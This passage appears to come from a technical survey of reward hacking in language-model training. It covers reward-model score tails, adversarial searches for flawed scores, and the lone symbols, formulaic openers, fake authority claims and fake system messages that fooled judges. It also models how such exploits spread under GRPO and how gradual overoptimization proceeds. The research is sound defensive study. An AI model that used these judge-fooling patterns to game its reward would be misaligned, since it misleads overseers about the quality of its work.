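The table shows the distribution of scores over the tokens that all ten models share. To calculate skewness, one expresses each score as a number of standard deviations from the mean, cubes it, and averages the results. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0, and a positive value usually means that the right tail is longer than the left. For comparison, an exponential distribution has a skewness of 2.

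| Reward model | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −9.27 | 1.01 | 0.071 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.88 | 0.44 | 0.437 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | −14.24 | 0.88 | 0.504 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.42 | 3.46 | 0.878 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.03 | below 0.04 | 1.055 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | −18.70 | 2.39 | 1.117 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.61 | 3.09 | 1.133 |
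| GRM-Gemma2-2B | −5.28 | 1.40 | 1.457 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | −6.78 | 1.61 | 1.672 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.14 | 0.18 | 1.763 |

All ten skewness values are positive, so most tokens get low scores and a few get much higher ones. The skew varies a lot, even between two versions of the same Skywork model.

#### A long right tail is not yet a separate mode

A gap separates an outlier mode from the other scores, and skewness can't show whether that gap exists. If 99% of scores follow a bell curve and the other 1% sit six standard deviations above its center, the skewness is about 1.2. A smooth distribution with a single peak can have the same skewness. A very small cluster may barely affect the skewness. Among 256,000 tokens, 20 that scored ten standard deviations above the mean would add less than 0.1.

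In GRM-Gemma2-2B, the top token was "LOVE", with a score of 4.56, about seven standard deviations above the mean. The scores of the top 20 or so tokens fell to about 3.9 in steps of no more than 0.13, so the distribution has a long tail without a gap near the top.

Many of these high scores are also deserved. "Love", "hope" and "wonder" are sensible answers to the question, and nearly all of the other tokens, such as fragments of code, are not. A reward model has to score the two groups differently to be useful here. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever instead, words with negative meanings scored higher, so the models were responding to the question.

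A few tokens scored well on both questions. "Depends" is a defensible answer to either, but it is harder to justify "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. On the question about the worst thing ever, eight of the ten models still scored common words higher after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was. The researchers suspect that this bias comes from the language models underlying the reward models.

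#### Adding two asterisks

The clearest signs of undeserved scores appeared in sequences of several tokens, which the researchers found with a search algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For GRM-Gemma2-2B, the highest-scoring single token was "LOVE", at 4.56. The search found that "LOVE" with two asterisks on each side, which is how language models often mark bold text, scored 9.05. "LIFE" with asterisks in front and a full stop after it scored 9.45.

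Bold type doesn't make "love" a better answer, and the same marks appeared next to "regret" and "despair" in the highest-scoring answers found for the worst thing ever. A policy could therefore use them to raise its score on more than one prompt. When the question didn't ask for one word, the search found longer, ungrammatical strings, including one that ended with "Cheers friend!", with scores up to 9.68.

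#### The influence of the base model

The words a reward model scores highest depend partly on the language model it was trained from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models on 27 versions of the "greatest thing" question. For the models based on Gemma, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring tokens concerned relationships, such as "Love" and "Harmony", and none concerned individual achievement or freedom. For those based on Llama, an average of 3.67 concerned relationships and 2.33 concerned individual achievement or freedom.

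Preference data can't fully explain this difference, because it persisted between reward models trained from Gemma and Llama on identical data with identical settings. It also appeared in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to these words before preference training.

These differences between reasonable answers are mild, but they suggest that the base model helps determine a score where the preference data leave it undetermined. If so, reward models built on different base models could have different flaws even when trained on the same comparisons, and testing one would not rule out flaws in another.

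### Long-tailed scores after a policy collapsed

Long tails have also appeared during training. In an early example, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy against a reward model (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*). The reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, but comparisons by people and GPT-4 did not show a matching improvement. The policy had settled into a few fixed response patterns that earned unusually high scores, a failure the researchers called pattern collapse.

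The reward model's scores for a random set of validation examples kept the same distribution while training was stable, but the distribution became long-tailed after the collapse. The reward model was the same throughout, so the change must have come from the policy's responses. A histogram made at the start of training would therefore not have predicted the long tail.

The collapsed policy met two of the conditions for an outlier mode because its responses shared fixed patterns and their quality didn't match their scores. The study describes a long tail but reports no gap, so it isn't clear evidence of a separate cluster. Other measurements showed the problem more directly, as responses became longer, the KL divergence rose, and the policy's next-token probabilities became more concentrated.

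#### Normalizing and clipping rewards

One way to limit the effect of extreme scores is to change them before they reach the optimizer. Zheng and colleagues tested the formula

adjusted reward = clip((r − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ),

where r is the raw reward. The mean and standard deviation describe the rewards in training, and the clip function replaces anything above δ with δ and anything below −δ with −δ.

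Suppose four responses have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 9, and the last is an exploit. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 3.54, so the normalized rewards are −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70. With δ = 0.3, one of the settings in the study, they become −0.3, −0.3, −0.28 and 0.3. The exploit's lead over the next-best response shrinks from 7 points to about 0.6, but it is still the only response with a positive reward because its high score pulled up the mean.

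The results were consistent with this. Clipping temporarily made training more stable than plain PPO, but the KL divergence and other warning signs kept rising even with δ = 0.3. The researchers inferred that the policy would still collapse with longer training. Looser limits led to higher rewards later in training, but not to better results in human evaluation. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation without clipping them made little difference.

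A KL penalty worked better over long runs. The final recipe combined normalization, loose clipping and a KL penalty with several other changes, and training remained stable for 10,000 steps. Without a gold score for every response, the researchers couldn't tell exactly how much hacking remained.

### Searching for a reward model's mistakes

Developers can look for flaws in a reward model before a policy finds them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, a method that trains a second policy to write responses that the reward model under test scores highly and another reward model scores very low. The search needs no human labels.

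They first rescaled both reward models to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If R₁ is the score from the model under test, R₂ is the score from the other model, and T(x) is the average R₁ of the starting policy's responses to prompt x, the adversarial policy's reward was

- R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above T(x)
- R₁ − C otherwise, with C chosen so that this is always lower than the first case.

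The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 on the first model and −3 on the second gets 31, while one that scores 3 on both gets −27. The large λ matters because two reward models can both score a response highly and differ only in how high the score is. Giving the models equal weight cut the success rate in a synthetic test from 92.9% to 16.4%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

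Finally, the researchers filtered the adversarial responses by R₁ − λR₂. They kept a response only if its value was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for ordinary responses from the starting policy (z > 1.96). In a normal distribution, only about 2.5% of values are that high. Without the filter, the success rate was 73.3%.

#### What the search found

The researchers attacked three leading reward models and had four people compare 50 pairs of responses for each method. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave the higher score to the response people thought was worse. As a baseline, the researchers trained a policy directly against each reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

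| Reward model | A kind of bad response that scored highly | Adv-RM success | Baseline success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeats the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Long text with gibberish in the middle | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Text without punctuation | 79% | 18% |

Each model had a different weakness. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other Nemotron model. This fits the idea that scores for responses outside the training data depend on the details of each model.

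The low baseline rates show that a reward model can have a serious flaw that ordinary training doesn't reach within a given number of steps. In the synthetic test, overtrained policies often still wrote good answers, with quirks such as excessive formatting.

A response only had to score above the starting policy's average to pass the threshold, so some of the successful attacks may have had fairly ordinary scores. The success rates therefore don't measure how often reward models give extreme scores. A policy could still exploit these errors, but they weren't necessarily outlier modes.

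#### Retraining on the mistakes

Bukharin and colleagues then paired each bad response with a response from the starting policy that had an above-average score, and labeled the ordinary response as the better one. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the search against it. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

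On real preference data, policies trained with the new reward models stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with a conventional reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%. In the synthetic test, the best quality a policy reached improved only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality declined later and less.

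Using many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another. The method also took 672 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips, three times as much as conventional training. It can miss any flaw that the two reward models share, because the search only finds responses they disagree about. The fact that the search stopped succeeding shows only that this kind of search could no longer find flaws easily.

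In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) find wrongly scored responses without a second reward model. They train a policy on reversed preferences, so that its responses should be bad, and choose from its likely next tokens those that the reward model scores highest. They also do the opposite to find good responses with low scores. They apply this to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, add the wrongly scored variants to the data, and retrain. This made reward models more robust on average to changes such as repetition and misspelling. The method depends on the reversed policy writing bad responses, which they checked with GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5.

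### Gibberish and a leading reward model in 2026

The gibberish described at the start of this section is much stronger evidence of a separate cluster. Zhang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and a related model based on Qwen3-8B. The Llama-based model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. They used reinforcement learning to search for text that scored highly but was not in any human language. The table gives average scores on 100 prompts for two versions of the search.

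| Text scored | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish from the first search | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Gibberish from the second search | 43.78 | 14.81 |

Random tokens, which served as a control, scored far below GPT-5's answers, so unfamiliarity alone does not produce a high score. Most unfamiliar text gets a low score, and finding the exceptions requires a search.

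In the second search against the Llama-based model, all 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The scores were also close together. Among the eight responses to each prompt, the lowest score averaged 42.78 and the highest 44.54. The responses were full of repeated fragments of code and foreign words, and were useless as answers. On these prompts, they meet all three conditions for an outlier mode.

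The researchers shortened responses from the first search and scored the results. The average score was about 7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's, but more than 30 at the full 2,048 tokens. Testing only the shorter versions would have missed the problem. This jump differs from the steady growth with length that the apology example might suggest. A simple trend that continues too far can't explain it, so at least some extreme scores must depend on more complicated interactions within the network.

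A normal policy would be unlikely to write this gibberish. The researchers converted their model's output into other tokens before scoring it, which took the search far outside ordinary language, and they used no KL penalty. The experiment shows that a top-ranked reward model can contain an extreme outlier mode, but not that ordinary training would find it. It also shows how quickly a rare success can spread once training rewards it. The converted responses had an average score of −18.15 before the second search, and the share that beat GPT-5's answers rose from about 1% to 100% by the end of it.

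## How training turns a rare exploit into a dominant one

The gibberish became dominant because the researchers had designed the training to find it. In two other experiments, the researchers wanted a policy that answered questions better, but exploits still became dominant.

### Two collapsed runs

In one training run by Zhao and colleagues, the policy ended up writing openers such as "Thought Process:" and little else. It trained on 30,000 questions in a single pass, with four sampled answers to each. As responses shrank and the KL divergence surged, the policy settled on thirteen openers, which made up 99% of its final outputs. The longest was "Sure, I can help you solve this problem. Here's my thought process:".

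The other collapse happened when Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and the judge saw only the answers that the checker rejected. This lets the judge accept correct answers that the checker rejected for unusual notation, but it also sends every empty answer to the judge. The judge was R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the one the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. For a gold score, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint.

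The training reward and the gold score stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward surged, and the gold score later fell steeply. The policy had started to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish.

The same judge failed sooner on two other datasets. The table gives the best accuracy any checkpoint reached, in percent, compared with training on the rule-based checker alone. The first two rows average six mathematics benchmarks, and the third is for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

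| Training data | Reward and gold score diverge | With the judge | Rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | about iteration 450 | 55.6 | 55.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | about iteration 400 | 55.5 | 58.7 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | about iteration 200 | 35.9 | 41.4 |

A flawed judge did not always lead to a collapse. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned their judge from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and they also trained a policy with that original model as the judge. The original model accepted gibberish about twice as often as the fine-tuned version (20.8% against 10.6%), although it accepted fewer deceptive answers overall. The policy did not exploit it, and the policy's best accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was 57.3%. They suggest that the policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original model's weaknesses.

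They also tried xVerify-3B, one of the discriminative judges that had rejected nearly every deceptive answer. The training reward was within 0.004 of the gold score at every checkpoint they reported, up to step 550.

### Exposure

A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes writes the exploit and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine these two conditions in a quantity they call exposure, the expected number of rewarded responses of a given pattern per training step:

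exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate.

Suppose each training step has 256 responses, the policy writes "{" in 4% of them, and the judge accepts "{" 63% of the time. The policy then writes "{" about ten times per step and is rewarded for it about 6.5 times. If it wrote "{" in only 0.3% of responses, it would get about one such reward every two steps. If it never wrote "{", the judge's weakness would not affect training.

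Both factors can be measured before training. Lyu and colleagues took the false-positive rates from their tests of single strings. To measure the propensity, they sampled 4,000 responses from the starting policy and counted each pattern with a rule-based detector, which ignored any response containing real mathematical work.

#### Planting exploits in the policy

One experiment was meant to test whether exposure predicts which exploit a policy will learn first. But the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced only 19 examples of the 14 patterns being studied in 174,760 responses. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, the exposure would have been below 0.03, or less than one reward every 30 steps.

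They therefore planted the exploits before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by exploits. Each exploit pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy and rotated these shares, so that a pattern that was rare in one version was common in another. The judge's false-positive rate for each pattern stayed the same across versions, so the effect of a pattern's initial frequency could be separated from the effect of its false-positive rate.

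The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four judges scored each of the three policies in one run on hard questions and another on easy ones, which makes 24 runs. The other three judges scored each policy on hard questions only, for nine more. The last three runs were controls without planted exploits. Hard questions were those the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy ones were those it had solved five to seven times. Each run had 300 steps of GRPO with no KL penalty, and each step used eight responses to each of 32 questions.

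Every ten steps, the researchers sampled 200 answers to separate questions. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of answers that used it, were wrong, and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

#### Which exploit came first

Policies learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

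No pattern with a starting exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. Lyu and colleagues got this threshold from the first 24 runs, and it correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with the other three judges.

The false-positive rate alone is still a useful screen. If we pick one exploited and one unexploited pattern at random from the first 24 runs, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, and the false-positive rate does so 93.7% of the time. Most patterns are easy to rule out because the judge nearly always rejects them. Propensity matters more for choosing among the patterns that remain. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict exploitation, since policies exploited the more accurate judges slightly more often.

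These experiments also suggest another reason why the policy in the earlier study by Huang and colleagues exploited the fine-tuned judge but not the original model. The policy may have been capable enough to exploit the original but received too few rewards for its exploits. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting policies against both judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" far more often than the original did, and it accepted "Thought process:" on 61% of problems, against 37% for the original. On hard questions, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. That was the only run with the original judge in which any pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92. Nobody measured how often the policy in the earlier study wrote these exploits, so this explanation remains a guess.

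#### Two patterns at a time

In the main runs, planted exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than one would expect by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments with only two planted patterns each, which together made up 3% or 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its factors would favor different patterns, and recorded their predictions before training.

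The table shows one of the two runs for each pair. "Claims authority" is a statement that the model's advanced algorithms have confirmed the answer, and "cites theorems" is a claim that unnamed theorems prove it.

| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claims authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| | Cites theorems | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | Never |
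| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Cites theorems | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
| | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | Never |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. A prediction based on the false-positive rate would have been wrong in four of them, and one based on propensity would have been wrong in the other two. However, one pattern had clearly higher exposure in every starting policy tested, so these runs provide little evidence about cases where the two exposures are close.

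### Slow growth, then a surge

In the main runs, a pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time Lyu and colleagues counted it as exploited. If an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to take hold, a pattern that earns them twice as fast should take hold in half the time. The data fit this well. For the first pattern exploited in each run, the best-fitting formula was

step at which exploitation begins ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03.

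Under the formula, exploitation starts at about step 41 for an exposure of 6.5 and about step 138 for an exposure of 2. The researchers used the formula to predict when exploitation would start in later runs, with a margin of a little under a factor of two either way. In all six two-pattern runs, exploitation began within the margin but earlier than the central prediction, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step.

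A simple model gives the same inverse relationship and shows why the end of the process looks so sudden. Suppose the policy picks from a list of complete responses, and each response has its own adjustable weight. Training can raise the weight of an exploit only when the policy samples it, so an exploit that is twice as common gets twice as many boosts. Each boost also multiplies the exploit's probability p by some factor, so it adds more when p is larger. While p is small, the two effects combine to give

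growth of p per step = c × p²,

where c depends on the learning rate and on how much more often the judge accepts the exploit than an average response. If p starts at p₀, then after t steps it is

p(t) = p₀ / (1 − c × p₀ × t).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(c × p₀), which is roughly when the exploit takes over. Suppose p₀ is 1% and this happens at step 100. At step 50 the exploit makes up only 2% of responses, so the average reward would show almost no sign of it. At step 90 it makes up 10%, and in the last ten steps it grows to nearly all responses.

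Changing a real policy's weights to favor one response also affects others, so the policy doesn't behave like a list of separate responses. Growth might then be closer to exponential, with p rising by a constant percentage per step, and the time to takeover would depend on the logarithm of the propensity. Lyu and colleagues checked a formula of that kind. Its correlation with the timing was 0.73, compared with −0.84 for exposure (negative because higher exposure means an earlier start). With only 14 cases, the difference doesn't rule out exponential growth.

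### How much each reward counts

Exposure is a count of rewards, but GRPO weights them unequally. It converts each reward into a group-normalized advantage, which depends on the rewards for the other responses to the same question.

Suppose a judge accepts a share q of a group of eight responses. The mean reward is q, so an accepted response is 1 − q above the mean and a rejected one is q below it. The squared deviations add up to

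8q × (1 − q)² + 8(1 − q) × q² = 8q(1 − q).

Dividing by seven, the usual correction for a small sample, and taking the square root gives the standard deviation, √(8q(1 − q)/7). The advantage of an accepted response is therefore

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the same formula without the factor of 7/8, because that version omits the small-sample correction.

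An accepted response has an advantage of 1.87 if the judge accepts 20% of responses, and 0.70 if it accepts 64%. These rates are close to the averages that Lyu and colleagues observed early in training on hard and easy questions, respectively. Training therefore reinforces a successful exploit over two and a half times as strongly when honest attempts mostly fail as when most attempts pass.

#### Why easy questions protected the judge

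Policies exploited the judge in seven of 12 runs on hard questions and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. Some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 on easy questions and still did not spread.

The larger advantage is only part of the reason. A policy also pays for failed exploits, because a rejected response has a negative advantage of −√(7q/(8(1 − q))). If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, the pattern's average advantage is

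√(7/8) × (f − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

The average advantage is positive only when the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the other responses in the group. For "{", with f = 0.63, the average advantage is about 1.0 on hard questions (q = 0.2) and slightly below zero on easy ones (q = 0.64). On easy questions, the policy still earns rewards for "{", but it would earn about as many by trying to solve the problem.

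Lyu and colleagues calculated another score by multiplying propensity by an average advantage of this kind. In the first 24 runs, this score ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure, mainly because it ranked patterns on easy questions lower. A developer who has already measured exposure needs only the judge's acceptance rate for ordinary responses from the starting policy to calculate this score.

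The comparison between hard and easy questions is imperfect because the two sets drew on their sources in different proportions. Removing the division by the standard deviation, as some versions of GRPO do, would probably not protect a judge, because the advantage of an accepted response would then be 1 − q, which is still about twice as large on the hard questions.

#### An extreme score from a reward model

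With a reward model, one exploit can score far above the rest of its group. Suppose seven responses all have the same score, and an eighth scores d points higher. The mean is d/8 above the seven, so the outlier lies 7d/8 above the mean. The squared deviations add up to

(7d/8)² + 7 × (d/8)² = 7d²/8.

Dividing by seven and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of d/√8. The outlier's advantage is

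(7d/8) / (d/√8) = 7/√8 ≈ 2.47.

The lead, d, cancels, so a response that leads by one point gets the same advantage as one that leads by 1,000. A response that is the only one in its group to fool a judge also gets this advantage, which is the highest possible in a group of eight.

Ordinary scores vary, so in the next table seven responses have scores of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the eighth is an outlier. The last column shows the advantage of a response scored 2 minus that of a response scored 0.

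| Outlier's score | Outlier's advantage | Advantage of a response scored 2 | Gap between 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.02 | 0.48 | 1.54 |
| 9 | 2.39 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| 90 | 2.47 | −0.32 | 0.06 |

An algorithm that only subtracted the mean would give the response scored 90 an advantage of about 78, which could ruin the policy in one update. GRPO's group normalization reduces that advantage to 2.47, but whenever the exploit appears, GRPO still reinforces it more than any other response in the group.

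The extreme score inflates the standard deviation so much that good and bad ordinary answers get nearly the same normalized score. With an outlier of 90, training discourages the best ordinary answers almost as strongly as the worst. From such a group, the policy learns to copy the exploit but learns almost nothing about writing better answers.

### When one exploit replaces another

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first exploit. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second pattern took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first.

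The two-pattern runs with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge show how this can happen. At first, the judge accepted about 22% of the policy's responses. By the formula above, the initial average advantage was about 1.1 for "{" and 1.4 for "Thought process:". Despite its lower advantage, "{" spread first because the policy wrote it about four times as often.

As "{" filled the groups, the share of accepted responses rose towards 69%, the judge's acceptance rate for "{". At that point "{" would do no better than the group average, so it would have no advantage. The judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time, so that opener still had an average advantage of about 0.3 and began to displace "{". "Thought process:" took hold 10 steps after "{" in one run and 130 steps after it in the other, and had replaced "{" by the end of both.

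A more reliable exploit can take over only if the policy still writes it. In one run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the judge accepted the claim about theorems 90% of the time and the claim of authority 61% of the time. But the policy had stopped writing the claim about theorems by the time the claim of authority dominated, so the less reliable exploit remained. In the second run with the same pair, the policy kept writing the claim about theorems, and that exploit took over.

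#### Blocking a single exploit

A developer who notices that a policy is exploiting "{" might add a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four of their runs with one pattern blocked from the start.

In two of the runs, the researchers blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which had not been the first one exploited. The policy still exploited the same pattern first as before. In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different one, which took only 10 steps longer than before in one run and 20 in the other.

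Blocking a pattern sets its exposure to zero but does not change the others, so the delay will be short if the next-highest exposure is nearly as large. A developer can estimate the delay with the timing formula. If the top two exposures are 4 and 3, blocking the first should delay exploitation from about step 67 to about step 91. If the second is only 0.5, the formula gives a step well beyond the 300 steps in these runs.

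Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the four blocked runs. In the fourth, it ranked the fake system message highest, but that message never spread. The judge accepted it 30% of the time but also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary responses, so the message had almost no advantage. The alternative score, based on average advantage, avoided this error but ranked the claim about theorems highest, while the policy exploited the claim of authority. Those two claims had almost equal exposures, at 2.15 and 2.04.

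### Runs without planted exploits

None of the three control runs led to exploitation. The policy wrote one of the 14 patterns only five times in 76,800 responses in another run without planted exploits, against the highly vulnerable R1-Distill-Verifier. The experiments therefore show what happens once a policy writes exploits fairly often, but not how it starts to do so. They also used only one policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, and only questions with whole-number answers. A larger policy might find exploits that the detectors don't cover.

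The two collapses at the start of this section show that planting isn't always necessary. One difference may be the amount of sampling. Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 responses per iteration, so their policy had written about 3.7 million responses by the time it began to exploit the judge. Even at the 1.5B policy's low exploit rate, about 400 of those would have been exploits.

A larger batch has opposing effects on exploitation. Exposure grows in proportion to the number of responses per step, but each response has less weight in the update because the training loss is an average over the batch. Lyu and colleagues used the same batch size throughout, so their threshold of 1.92 may not apply to others.

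Sampling can't explain the other collapse, since Zhao and colleagues drew only about 120,000 responses in the whole run. The kind of exploit may have mattered more. A normal solution often begins with an opener such as "Let's solve this problem step by step.", so the policy only had to stop after it. It had no similar reason to write "{" on its own. The policy could therefore have been much more likely to produce a lone opener, but the researchers did not report how often the starting policy did so.

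A policy may also find a more common mistake to exploit. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on grade-school arithmetic without planting an exploit. The judges saw the question and the solution but no reference answer, and the reward rose with the judge's confidence that the solution was correct. Exploitation began within about 50 steps on average for every combination of policy and judge. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge and a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the share of the policy's wrong answers that the judge accepted as correct rose from 27% to 86%.

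These policies wrote fluent solutions with mistakes in them, rather than openers or symbols. In one example, the task was to find how many pictures three children had drawn in total. The policy correctly worked out that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted it.

Exposure helps explain this too. The policy generated 64 responses per step, about three-quarters of them were wrong, and the judge initially accepted 27% of the wrong ones. Ordinary mistakes therefore received roughly 13 rewards per step from the start, far more than a rare symbol could. But these mistakes had no feature in common and looked much like the policy's correct solutions, so a search for a separate cluster of strange responses would probably have missed them.

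## How sudden clusters differ from gradual overoptimization

In gradual overoptimization, most of a policy's responses drift a little further towards whatever the grader overrates, so the policy can lose quality without settling on any single exploit. The grader's average score rises, as it does when a cluster takes over, but the causes differ, and a remedy for one may do little for the other.

### The gradual pattern

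The standard measurements of gradual overoptimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the gold score. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of those labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked both the smaller models' scores and the gold score.

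They optimized with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with *best-of-n sampling*, which doesn't change the policy's weights. Best-of-n draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so a larger n means stronger optimization. Its KL divergence from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.64 for the best of 4 responses and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

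If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score, measured from its starting value, follows

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast further optimization erodes the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score at d = 2 and returns to its starting value at d = 4. In general, best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. Both curves bend slowly, without jumps.

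Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results of a later experiment with n up to 60,000 well. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits some methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's comparisons as the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

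#### What the coefficients mean

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to different versions of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

In the first version, the grader's score is the true quality plus random noise, so selecting for a high score selects partly for favorable noise. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any increase in the score is a real gain in quality. This makes α smaller than the grader's score would suggest, but it can't make the gold score fall.

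The researchers explain the decline differently, attributing it mostly to responses outside the reward model's training data, like the one with 40 apologies in the earlier example. This effect shows up mainly in β, which shrank smoothly as the reward models grew.

A 6-billion-parameter policy did not overoptimize more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, since it limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. The finding about the penalty may depend on the experiment's settings.

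They also warn against extrapolating the curves, because a policy that actively manipulated its grader might cause "phase changes" that break the trends. They thought their own models were too weak to do this. The collapses in the previous section show that a sudden break can happen with a policy of only 7 billion parameters, after it produces a rewarded output by accident and without any strategy.

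### Gradual decline with rubrics

Many developers now train policies on open-ended tasks with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This reward is finer-grained than a single yes or no, and it also produces gradual overoptimization.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions, and Sonnet's grades served as the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points by step 600. On science questions, the gold score declined more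 steeply, falling about 22 points from its peak.

A gold judge that was simply stricter could explain a constant gap between the two judges' scores, but not a gold score that falls while the other judge's score rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gold judge's errors could still have changed as the policy's style changed. They checked which criteria the two judges disagreed on, and in nearly every disagreement GPT-4o-mini accepted a criterion that Claude rejected.

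*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a decline consists of. The experiment also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, with three stronger models as a reference panel. Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% over the run. On an outside medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

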